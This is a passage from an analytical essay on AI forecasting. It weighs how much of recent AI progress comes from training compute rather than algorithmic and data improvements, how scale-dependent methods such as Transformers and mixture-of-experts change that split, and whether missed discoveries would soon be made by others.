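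Fitting lines to so few models is also unreliable. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair would imply that efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, each year.

Anson Ho, who worked on both Epoch AI papers, now guesses that the true rate is about tenfold a year once post-training is included. His 80% interval is 2 to 50, the range used in the threshold model above, and he says his guess could change from one day to the next.

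To compare the estimates, we assume that training compute grows fourfold a year, or 0.60 orders of magnitude. Under each estimate, the share of growth in effective compute that comes from training compute is 0.60 divided by the total yearly growth in orders of magnitude.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute's share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill, first-pass correction | 1.13× | 92% |
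| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3× | 56% |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6× | 44% |
| Anson Ho of Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 38% |
| MIRI, catch-up progress | 16× to 60× | 33% to 25% |

So compute supplies between a quarter and nine-tenths of the growth, and probably a bit less than half. That is consistent with the "much" in premise 2, but the scaling view is harder to defend if it means that compute supplies "nearly all" of the growth.

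If compute accounts for a smaller share of progress, a halt in research would delay transformative AI more, but chance in the timing of discoveries would shift the arrival date less. In the example with 6 orders of magnitude to go, suppose that doubling the number of small improvements raises algorithmic growth from 0.5 to 1.0 orders of magnitude a year. Stopping research altogether would then delay transformative AI by about 5.6 years instead of 4. If research continued, the standard deviation of the arrival date would fall from 0.44 to 0.37 years. If the growth came instead from hundredfold discoveries, arriving twice as often as before, the standard deviation would fall from 2.0 to 1.6 years. The spread depends far more on whether algorithmic progress comes from many small improvements or a few large discoveries, which none of the estimates in the table measures.

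### Better data

If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold each year, it would have fallen about a millionfold between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. Anson Ho finds this suspicious because the two designs are not very different. Gundlach and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that a few older innovations became more valuable as developers scaled them up, which may explain part of the drop. Better training data, which the residual also includes, may explain another part.

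In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues from his experience in the field that most of what is counted as algorithmic progress comes from better data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has practically the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2, yet performs vastly better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the tests used to compare models. He admits that he has no detailed evidence, and proposes training models with old and new methods on both old and new data, with compute held fixed, to see where the gains come from.

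Patel and Han (2026) ran much the same experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained the combinations from scratch. At 10¹⁹ operations, the best data cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, and the best recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of gain hardly depended on each other. Together they multiplied efficiency by 1.57 a year, well below the usual estimate of 3.

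The experiment was tiny by current standards (GPT-3 took about 30,000 times more compute than their largest runs), and Patel and Han give several reasons for caution. Small models benefit more from careful selection of data, because they have less capacity to absorb low-quality data. Many improvements to models matter mainly because they prevent failures in huge training runs, a benefit that a small experiment can't measure. The tests were also fairly easy, so a benchmark of advanced coding might have given a different split.

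A rougher check supports the same conclusion. *Nanochat*, a small project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of training, while OpenAI spent about $43,000 seven years earlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that this 600-fold saving combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning the software to the hardware, and 8 from better data. It also argues more generally that core algorithms other than the Transformer have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

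If data explains much of the residual, the case for robust timelines gets stronger, even though compute then explains less of the progress. Developers can buy better data. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply it, each have yearly revenue of about a billion dollars. Paying thousands of experts to write problems and worked solutions depends much less on luck than waiting for a new architecture does. Researchers still have to find out which data works, but they can test filters and mixtures one after another, and if they miss one, they have many others to try.

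If developers improve scores by collecting examples of whatever the tests measure, the capability trends partly reflect how well the training data covers the tests. Millidge himself moved towards longer timelines for this reason. He doubts that anyone can reach AGI by paying experts to produce training data for every human skill, and thinks the need for so much tailored data shows that current systems lack some central ability to learn. If he is right, researchers could still be missing a required discovery while every capability index keeps rising on schedule.

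### The change of pace in 2024

In April 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise by about 15 points a year, up from about 8. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40% from October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several kinds of curve by how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures.

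Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models. Developers train these with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the approaches that succeed more likely. But the post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the start of the faster trend to February or March 2024, months before OpenAI released o1-preview, the first model of this kind, in September. Several models on the faster trend are also not reasoning models.

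The speed-up is also less certain than it looks in the charts. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested their method of detecting accelerations on synthetic data that contained no acceleration, and it still detected one 38% of the time. On the real data it found a 1.95-fold increase, just under the twofold threshold they had set. METR's trend is some evidence for a speed-up, but METR and the index cover many of the same models and test overlapping skills, so a shared flaw could affect both. A real acceleration still seems more likely than not.

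If reasoning models did cause the speedup, a late discovery would delay progress much more than the threshold model implies. In that model, a late idea causes no delay if it arrives before the threshold. But when an idea raises the pace from 8 points a year to 15, each year without it leaves a run 7 points behind, which takes almost six months to make up even at the faster pace. A run in which the idea came three years late would reach any given later score about 17 months late. However, the higher pace may also reflect a backlog of gains that the new method made available, in which case a run that started late might collect them faster and catch up.

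### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

The clearest evidence against training compute as the main driver of capability comes from two OpenAI models. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025, and GPT-5 in August. On the capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high setting, scores 2.65, a difference equal to a full year of progress at the usual rate. If the average return to compute that they estimate holds here, a developer using GPT-4.5's methods would have needed about 28 times its training compute to reach GPT-5's score.

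GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published figures for either, but SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o, an older and smaller model, as their base. It attributes 18 months of OpenAI's gains entirely to post-training and more reinforcement learning. Anson Ho observes that capabilities across the field also improved over about a year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

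Defenders of the scaling view can reply that reinforcement learning and letting a model reason for longer before it answers are also ways of using compute. GPT-5's score comes from a setting in which it reasons at length, whereas GPT-4.5 isn't a reasoning model. Some of the 28-fold gain therefore comes from compute that OpenAI uses when people run the model, which a count of training compute leaves out. On this view, capability kept following compute, but forecasters were counting only one kind of it.

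That reply supports only a broad claim about compute, not the narrower one that the forecasts rely on. A forecaster who expected capability to track the size of training runs would still have been wrong about 2025. Discovery also still mattered, because OpenAI already had the chips and its researchers had to learn how to use them to produce better reasoning. If nobody had got this to work until 2027, the same chips would have produced weaker systems in the meantime.

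Millidge gives a reason to think that such a long delay was unlikely. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward, and earlier models were too weak to produce enough of them. It could start to work once ordinary training had made models good enough to solve some hard problems unaided. If so, when that happened depended largely on the growth of compute and data, and luck affected only how soon afterwards somebody noticed.

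### One smooth history

Much of the straightness of these trends comes from combining many results, so it is weak evidence that luck has little effect. If scores on 38 benchmarks each jump once, at different times, their average rises in 38 small steps, and a forecaster looking only at the average couldn't tell that every skill had arrived suddenly. This matters if transformative AI depends on one particular skill, such as learning on the job, because that skill might not arrive until someone has a particular idea.

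The trend line also follows whichever laboratory is ahead. When one stalls, another usually releases a better model within months, so the line doesn't show the stall. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the ten best models, which came from several companies, were within about 0.2 units of one another, or less than five months of progress. Unlike averaging benchmarks, having several laboratories this close together makes the arrival date itself somewhat less dependent on luck, because only one of them has to reach the threshold, though it doesn't help if they all miss the same idea.

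The record is also short. In the earlier example, where discoveries worth a factor of 100 come every four years on average, 37% of four-year periods and 8% of ten-year periods contain no discovery. In those periods, growing compute would produce an almost perfectly straight trend even though progress in the field depends heavily on luck. Genewein and colleagues attribute most efficiency gains to many incremental changes, while Gundlach and colleagues see long quiet periods and rare big transitions. A straight trend is compatible with either account.

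Small departures from the trend line carry some information about the role of luck. If luck consisted only of many independent surprises, a forecaster could measure how far capability strays from its trend each year and calculate how widely the thousand arrival dates would spread. But luck can also change the slope of the trend, which may cause no departures from it. Suppose the reruns start in 2012, half find methods that yield 8 points a year, half find methods that yield 15, and every run follows a perfectly straight line. A forecaster in one run could fit its trend without error and not know that about half the other runs were improving at a different rate.

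## Algorithms whose gains grow with compute

Premise 3 holds if algorithmic gains are many and small, or if they follow from the growth of compute. The threshold model left out the second possibility. Some methods save a larger fraction of compute when a developer uses more of it. If these methods account for most of the gains, then much of what forecasters count as algorithmic progress results from buying more chips.

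### A shift or a change of slope

A scaling law is a downward-sloping straight line on a graph of a model's error against its training compute, when both axes are logarithmic and the error that no model can avoid is left out. A better training method gives a second, lower line. The method's compute-equivalent gain is the horizontal distance between the two lines at a given level of error.

If the lines are parallel, the distance between them is the same everywhere, and the method is scale-invariant. If it halves the compute needed in a small experiment, it also halves it in the largest training run. If the lower line is steeper, the lines move apart and the method is scale-dependent. It may look useless in a small experiment but save 99% of the compute in a large one.

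In symbols, suppose the avoidable error falls as C^(−a) with the old method and as C^(−b) with the new one. A model trained with the new method on compute C then matches a model trained with the old method on k × C^(b/a), where k is a constant, so

gain = k × C^(b/a − 1)

When a and b are equal, the gain is k at every scale. When b is a third larger than a, each tenfold increase in compute slightly more than doubles the gain.

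### Rebuilding ten years of progress from its parts

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the 22,000-fold gain by fitting a trend to hundreds of models, without listing the ideas that produced it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct the total from the gains due to individual ideas.

They started with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapped one modern component at a time for its predecessor, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same error. Most components made little difference. A newer activation function (the non-linear step inside each layer) reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44, and a newer learning-rate schedule by less than 1.05. The largest gains came from moving the normalisation step (a factor of 1.87), which keeps the numbers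 inside the network in a manageable range, and from a better optimiser (1.67), the procedure that adjusts the parameters.

Multiplying these factors overstates their combined effect. When the researchers reversed four improvements at once, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, while multiplying the separate measurements implied 3.55 times as much. When they went back to an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads text one word at a time, the product of the separate gains was 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run far worse than the original Model T did, so judging engines by such a swap would give the modern engine too much credit.

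In a rerun where the field never found one of these components, researchers would design the rest of their models around the older part, so the field would probably lose less than the separate measurement suggests. The exact figures are uncertain, though. Comparing fitted lines gives 1.33, while individual training curves give 2.7.

Gains of this size are far below 22,000, so Gundlach and colleagues looked for changes of slope. They trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes up to about 29 million parameters and fitted a line to the results for each design. The slope was −0.067 for the LSTM, −0.089 for a Transformer with components from around 2017, and −0.093 for a modern Transformer. At these slopes, each tenfold increase in the compute of a 2017-style Transformer multiplies its gain over the LSTM by 10^(0.089/0.067 − 1), or about 2.1. The gap grew from 7.9-fold to more than twentyfold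 within the range of the experiments.

They then extended the lines to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the budget they assign to a notable model in 2023. (The very largest models used far more. GPT-3 had already used more than twenty times as much in 2020.) At that scale they account for a total gain of 3,360 since 2012:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 2.55 |
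| Corrected model sizing | 3.7 | 0.57 |
| Scale-invariant innovations | 2.6 | 0.41 |

The first two rows make up 88% of the total in orders of magnitude. "Corrected model sizing" is a 2022 revision of the rules for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text. Its gain is calculated from a formula, not measured in experiments. The gain is roughly nothing at 10¹⁹ operations, a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴, so it also depends on scale, although its two curves are not both straight lines. The 2.6 in the last row combines the 1.33 from the small components with an assumed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, a later refinement of the Transformer.

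### How far to trust the 3,360

The largest experiments used around 10¹⁷ operations, so the total depends on extending two lines across about five orders of magnitude, where a small change in slope has a large effect. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by changing the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction while keeping the lines consistent with the errors measured at 10¹⁶ operations. The total then ranged from 485 to 35,860. Without that constraint, it ranges from 17 to 2.16 million, but those lines don't fit the experiments. The two scale-dependent changes still supplied most of the gain in every case, so their share of the gain is less sensitive to the slopes than the total is.

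The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs. When the team switched off dropout, a standard precaution that randomly disables parts of a network during training, the error of one small LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. More discoveries like that could narrow the gap or change the slope. One earlier study of speech models found a steeper slope for Transformers, but another, which compared Transformers with hybrids of Transformers and LSTMs, found little difference in how they benefited from more data.

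The paper treats the slopes of the 2017 and modern Transformers, −0.089 and −0.093, as practically the same. But over five orders of magnitude of compute, the modern version's slightly steeper slope would alone multiply the gain by about 1.7, more than the whole measured gain from the four components.

The total is also incomplete. The paper includes no experiments on training data, which Millidge and others consider the main source of recent progress. It cites a comparison of datasets in which the largest claimed gain was tenfold, though most of the common web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. It also leaves out post-training, including the reasoning models behind many of the gains since 2024. The total of 3,360 is smaller than 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5, and the gap could come from better data, many small ideas, or 22,000 being an overestimate.

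### The same models, two rates of progress

Because of scale dependence, the rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline new models are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers. Each uses more compute than the last, but all use the same recipe, so the series involves no new discoveries.

Compared with LSTMs, these models show algorithmic progress of 63% a year, so a gain that starts at 3,360 reaches about 14,600 three years later. Compared with ordinary Transformers, the gain stays at 2, so the rate of progress is zero.

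Both calculations are correct, because they measure effective compute in different units. Suppose transformative AI needs a thousand times more compute than today's largest training run, using today's methods. If compute grows fourfold a year, that takes five years. In LSTM units, the goal is about 4.1 orders of magnitude away instead of 3, but effective compute grows by 0.81 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.60. It still takes five years, although a quarter of the growth now looks like algorithmic progress. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with small budgets catch up with the frontier, uses the same equivalence. In its equations, a steeper scaling law has the same effect as multiplying a growth rate by a constant.

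A forecast can easily go wrong by measuring distance and progress against different baselines. The distance to transformative AI is usually a guess about how much compute today's methods would need, while the rate of progress comes from a historical record that goes back to LSTMs. In the threshold example, algorithms add 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. If 0.2 of that is only the Transformer's widening lead over the LSTM, new ideas add 0.3, and transformative AI is 6.3 years away instead of 5.2. This error is in the rate, and it would be the same in all thousand reruns.

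Another way to separate ideas from compute is to hold compute fixed. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the improvements adopted between 2017 and 2025 together cut the compute needed for a given error by a factor of 21,400 at the scale of the largest models, but only 155 at 10¹⁸ operations. That is a halving about every 7 months at the largest scale and every 13 months at the smaller one. The 21,400 appears to come from an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. The slopes in the current version give lower totals at large scale but still imply a gain of about 150 at 10¹⁸ operations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Gundlach paper's findings as yearly gains of 1.5 times at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier.

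Nearly all of the 155 comes from a single discovery, the Transformer, so even the slower rate at fixed compute isn't evidence of a steady supply of ideas.

### Do other methods behave this way?

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), which appeared a few months before the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, sorted well-known improvements by whether they help at any scale or mainly at a large one. Among those it classed as compute-dependent, it estimated from published results gains of 20 to 50 times for the Transformer, 7 to 11 times for mixture-of-experts models and about 5 to 7 times for sparse attention, which lets a model look back at only some of the preceding text. The Transformer estimate was based on translation systems from 2017. The best older system for translating English into German used 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, and a basic Transformer did better with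 3.3 × 10¹⁸. Improvements that work at any scale had much smaller gains, about 1.7 times each for layer normalisation and a newer encoding of word order.

Henry Josephson, a member of the team, wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. That figure depends on counting factors instead of orders of magnitude. If the estimates multiply, the share in orders of magnitude is between 86% and 89%, very close to the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues found. This agreement offers only limited support for either figure, because the Transformer supplies a large part of both totals.

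The team's own experiments are weaker evidence. They trained small language models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each, when full training of the larger one would take about 600,000. Sparse attention was harmful in the smaller model, with a gain of 0.52, and roughly neutral in the larger one, at 0.96. Multi-query attention went from 0.67 to 0.93. So the harm faded with scale, but no benefit appeared. The combined gain of the methods that should have worked equally well at any scale fell from 3.5 to 1.8, which would make them scale-dependent too, with gains that shrink as models grow. It is hard to say whether either trend is real from only two model sizes, about a factor of two apart.

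Mixture-of-experts models have had much better tests. Such a model contains many small sub-networks, called "experts", and sends each piece of text to only a few of them, so it can have many parameters without using them all at every step. The idea dates from 1991, long before anyone had enough compute to benefit much from it.

*Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) found that the advantage of routed models over ordinary "dense" models shrank as models grew. But Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, reported that the advantage widens with model size and training budget, and that the usual expert size is suboptimal at almost any budget. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), from the team behind the Ling models, also found that the gain rose with the budget, averaging a factor of about 3 between 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ operations.

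Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the most thorough evidence in *Towards Greater Leverage*. They trained more than 300 models at the company Ant Group and fitted a formula for the gain, which predicted a factor of more than 7 at 10²² operations. They then tested the formula well beyond the scale of most of their experiments by training a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion parameters at a time and a dense model with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens (word fragments). The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with less than a seventh of the compute.

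Their fitted coefficients imply that the gain grows by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute, much more slowly than the Transformer's gain over the LSTM. But if compute grows fourfold a year, the series of models that made zero progress in the example would instead improve by about 15% a year compared with dense Transformers.

The size of the gain remains disputed. Forethought infers a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰ operations from the results of Krajewski and colleagues, several times what the Ling team measured at similar budgets. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) uses a 40% saving at that budget in an illustration, a gain of only 1.7 times. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, points out that adding experts can mainly shift the line without changing its slope. It seems fairly safe to conclude that the gain grows over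 the range people have tested, and that the fixed factor of 2 used by Gundlach and colleagues is too low for recent designs.

The method's advantage changed from shrinking with compute to growing with it, apparently because researchers adjusted the size and number of the experts and trained them on more data. If so, such a change can come from many small discoveries, and its timing would then depend less on luck than the timing of a single invention.

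### Reinforcement learning, data and smaller models

Reinforcement learning is behind much of the progress since 2024, but nobody has measured how the gain from it changes with compute. The gain plausibly grows, and Forethought thinks this very likely, partly for the reason Millidge gave (weak models have too few successes to learn from) and partly because small models stop improving at a lower level than large ones. A clean comparison is difficult because reinforcement learning comes after several other stages of training, each with its own choices. The main benefit of reinforcement learning may also be that models get better at tasks unlike those they practised on, which researchers have no agreed way to measure.

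Some gains may shrink with scale. Forethought cites a paper claiming that data filtering helps when compute is scarce, but that using no filter is best when there is enough compute. If so, Patel and Han's finding that data explained most of the progress in small models would apply less to large ones.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with the idea that algorithmic gains grow with compute. It attributes progress at the frontier mainly to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training compute, with shared algorithmic progress adding only a factor of 7.5. Yet the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by a factor of as much as 8,000. If algorithmic gains grew with compute, one would expect the largest gains in the largest models.

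The two accounts may measure different things. The study covers recent language models, so the switch from LSTMs to Transformers probably happened before its data begin. The account of Gundlach and colleagues also predicts little algorithmic progress at the frontier when existing Transformers are the baseline. But it doesn't explain why small models became so much cheaper. Better data and distillation from large models could explain that, but their experiments included neither.

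### What this does to the thousand dates

The reruns all start with the Transformer, correct model sizing and mixture-of-experts models already known. Any extra benefit these bring at larger scale therefore appears in every run, on a schedule set by chips and money. A few old ideas and a growing budget may have been enough to produce a straight historical trend that seemed to need a constant supply of new ideas.

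This reduces the delay that bad luck can cause. In the threshold example, compute alone still takes 9.2 years. If new ideas add only 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, the expected date is 6.3 years away, so a complete failure of research would delay arrival by 2.9 years instead of 4. The standard deviation hardly changes, rising from 0.44 years with ten small improvements a year to 0.46 with six, because fewer ideas add randomness each year but the slower pace gives it more time to accumulate.

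Missing a new scale-dependent idea altogether causes a longer delay. If the Transformer's gain is 352-fold rather than the 10- to 50-fold estimated earlier, the delay from losing it rises from 0.87 to 1.5 years to about 2.2 years. The real delay would be longer, because an LSTM also improves less than a Transformer with each further tenfold increase in compute.

Suppose a future method improves on the Transformer's slope as the Transformer improved on the LSTM's, but gives no gain at today's compute. With the other growth rates unchanged from the original example, a run that finds the method early enough reaches transformative AI in 4.4 years, and a run that never finds it takes 5.2. If the distance were 12 orders of magnitude instead of 6, the two times would be 8.8 and 10.4 years. Doubling the distance doubles the delay from missing the method, whereas missing a fixed tenfold gain delays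 arrival by 0.87 years at any distance. If the new method also gave a tenfold gain from the start, the gap at 6 orders of magnitude would be about a year and a half.

As with a fixed gain, finding the method late does not change the arrival date if it is found before the threshold. A run that finds it in year 3 immediately gets a gain of about 4.4 and catches up with a run that had it all along. Forethought makes the same point with an example in which a method worth a factor of 3 today is worth 100 when someone discovers it later at greater scale. The longer such a method goes undiscovered, the larger the gain from finding it, and a hundredfold gain is hard to overlook even in a badly run experiment. Growing compute would then bring the discovery dates in different reruns closer together.

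Such ideas are rare, so chance averages out much less than it does over many coin tosses. Two changes accounted for almost nine-tenths of the measured gain over eleven years, and one of them corrected a mistake. If large changes arrive at random at that rate, there is a 39% chance of seeing none in the next 5.2 years. The rate itself is also uncertain, because two events are consistent with an average wait of anywhere from about a year and a half to 45 years.

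Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, describes a less extreme pattern inside the companies. Epoch AI's newsletter quotes him as saying that every frontier company regularly finds gains of around 1.2 times, sometimes around 2 times, and once in a while around 10 times. Companies publish little of this, so a reconstruction from public papers could miss many of the small, regular gains.

While compute keeps growing, slope changes have a limited effect on the arrival date. If changes like the one in the example occur at the recorded rate of two every eleven years, and only the first one counts, they add a standard deviation of about 0.4 years, which is no more than the many small gains add.

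So the steady reading fits a future in which compute keeps growing quickly and existing designs can reach the threshold. Premise 3 then holds well enough, though more because gains grow with compute than because there are many of them. If compute stops growing or existing designs stop improving, the lumpy reading fits better. Old ideas can then no longer produce larger gains at larger scale, and progress depends on small, overlapping improvements and on rare changes whose timing nobody can plan.

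It is unclear how rare they would be without growing compute. Josephson thinks researchers need large experiments to recognise the most valuable ideas. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI takeoff, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few runs worldwide are at frontier scale. Josephson replies in Epoch AI's newsletter that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of top chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale because they expected compute to grow. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for different ideas and found more that work at small scale. If so, the meagre gains at 10¹⁸ operations understate what research can do without more compute.

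## Whether a missed discovery would soon be made by others

Premise 4 is that when one group misses a discovery, another soon makes it. Without this premise, bad luck with large ideas could undermine the argument. In the threshold example, "soon" can mean several years, because a late idea doesn't delay transformative AI if it arrives before the threshold is reached. So the premise depends on whether missed ideas usually stay missed for months, years or decades.

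### Counting discoveries made twice

A "multiple" is a discovery that two or more people make independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 of them. They had searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for parallel discoveries made between 1420 and 1901 (Kelly 2010). At least six men claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway, and Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway had become inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. In 1961 another sociologist, Robert Merton, put forward the bolder hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). He thought discoveries with only one discoverer were the odd cases that needed explaining.

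*The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (Lemley, 2011) finds the same pattern in famous inventions such as the steamboat and the telephone, and gives reasons for it. For example, when batteries suddenly become cheaper and last longer, many inventors see at once that they can make portable versions of existing devices. AI research looks similar, since the leading laboratories get faster chips at about the same time.

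But a list of multiples can't show how common multiples are. It leaves out every idea that only one person had, and ideas that nobody had leave no record. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) conceded that we usually don't know how many others worked on the same problem and failed. *Progression of the Inevitable* points out that convincing proof would require rerunning history.

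Studies that count all the work in a field find far fewer cases of independent discovery. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects several. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had beaten them to the result they were working on, which suggests a risk of being beaten of about 2.5% over a whole project. In structural biology, where researchers register nearly every protein structure before publishing it, 2.9% of proteins had independent discoverers. The figure for American patents was at most 0.02%.

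Clancy uses these rates to estimate how long a dropped idea would stay undiscovered. If the chance that somebody else publishes it is 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody does within twenty years is 54% to 67%. But important ideas attract more people. The most popular group of proteins had almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical group. If the chance for an important idea is 10% a year, a figure Clancy uses only as an illustration, the chance that nobody publishes it within twenty years falls to 12%.

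Lemley and Clancy can therefore both be right, because Lemley looks mainly at famous inventions and Clancy at ordinary papers. An idea would have to be important for missing it to noticeably delay transformative AI, so it might resemble Lemley's inventions more than Clancy's papers. But as Clancy says, few people look for ideas whose importance is obvious only afterwards.

### The Transformer

Google researchers and their collaborators published the Transformer in June 2017. Its main component, attention, lets a network draw on the parts of a text that matter most for the next word. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio had added attention to a recurrent translation network in September 2014. In 2016, Parikh and colleagues at Google used attention without a recurrent network to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In May 2017, about five weeks before the Transformer, Gehring and colleagues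 at Facebook published a translation system that kept attention but replaced the recurrent network with convolutions, which process a text in overlapping windows. Their system was faster and more accurate than the best recurrent systems.

By the summer of 2017 two large companies had translation systems without recurrence, and the remaining step was to drop the convolutions too and rely almost entirely on attention. If the Google team had never met, a fair guess is that somebody else would have taken that step one to three years later. This is only a guess, because nobody published an independent Transformer in the following months, and once the Google team's paper was out nobody had reason to invent it again.

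Another design might also have worked in place of the Transformer. In December 2023 Gu and Dao published Mamba, a descendant of recurrent networks that uses no attention, and reported that it matched Transformers of twice its size. Their largest model had only about three billion parameters, and they could draw on what researchers had learned from Transformers. But researchers had spent most of the six and a half years since 2017 improving the Transformer, and they might have reached something like Mamba sooner if they had still been relying on recurrent networks.

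### Reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the current reasoning models, on 12 September 2024, and rivals caught up in little more than four months. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks after o1-preview, Alibaba followed within days, and Google released one in December. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published its full model, R1, with a description of the method, and another Chinese company, Moonshot, described a similar method at about the same time.

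This is very good evidence about imitation but much weaker evidence about independent discovery. OpenAI hid the model's raw reasoning and most details of its training. But it announced that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason at length, and it published charts showing that accuracy rose with both the amount of that training and the time the model spent thinking. Its rivals therefore knew that the approach worked and roughly where to look. If OpenAI had missed the idea, they would have known neither of these things.

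Some of them were already close, though. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, DeepSeek published a mathematics model trained by reinforcement learning, using the algorithm it later used for R1. That model didn't reason at great length, and DeepSeek might have taken a while to scale up the method without a rival's example. Still, DeepSeek went from the mathematics model to R1 in eleven months, so a delay of about a year without o1 is more plausible than one of five years.

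### The sizing error

The field has also had some bad luck whose effect we can estimate. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for dividing training compute between a larger model and more text. Under this rule, developers with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They demonstrated this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that did better than DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, with the same training compute.

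The mistake seems to have come from three small technical details. Porian and colleagues (2024) traced the disagreement to how Kaplan and colleagues counted the compute used by a model's last layer, how long they spent gradually raising the learning rate at the start of training, and how they tuned the optimiser for models of different sizes. In another run of history, somebody might have made these choices differently and found the right rule in 2020.

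The correction was worth a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² operations, according to Gundlach and colleagues. At the growth rate in the threshold example, the cost in time is

log₁₀(3.7) / 1.15 = 0.57 / 1.15 ≈ 0.49 years

or about six months. The gain grows with scale, so the loss does too. It comes to about ten months where the correction is worth a factor of 10, which Forethought gives as the minimum for the largest models, and about thirteen months at 10²⁴ operations, where the factor is 18.

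These figures assume that developers followed the rule exactly, but OpenAI didn't. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, a less lopsided split than the rule recommended. For that split, the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues gives a waste of about a factor of 3, and a later refit of their data by Besiroglu and colleagues gives about 1.7. The mistake therefore set GPT-3 back by between two and five months.

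The mistake lasted 26 months, and in that time other groups mostly repeated it. AI21 Labs trained a model with 178 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, and Microsoft and Nvidia trained one with 530 billion parameters on 270 billion tokens. DeepMind trained Gopher on 300 billion tokens before its own researchers found the error. These were separate, well-funded teams, but they had all read the same paper, so they weren't independent in the sense that premise 4 requires.

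However, somebody found the error long before the threshold, so in the threshold model it has no effect on the date. If nobody had ever corrected it, the loss would have kept growing with compute.

### Whether more compute makes ideas easier to find

Forethought gives a reason to expect that discoveries with large benefits would not stay missed for long. To get a new method accepted, researchers have to show that it beats an established one that others have tuned for years. A small gain can easily disappear if they implement the new method badly. But the gain from a scale-dependent method grows with compute, so eventually even a bad implementation outperforms the established method.

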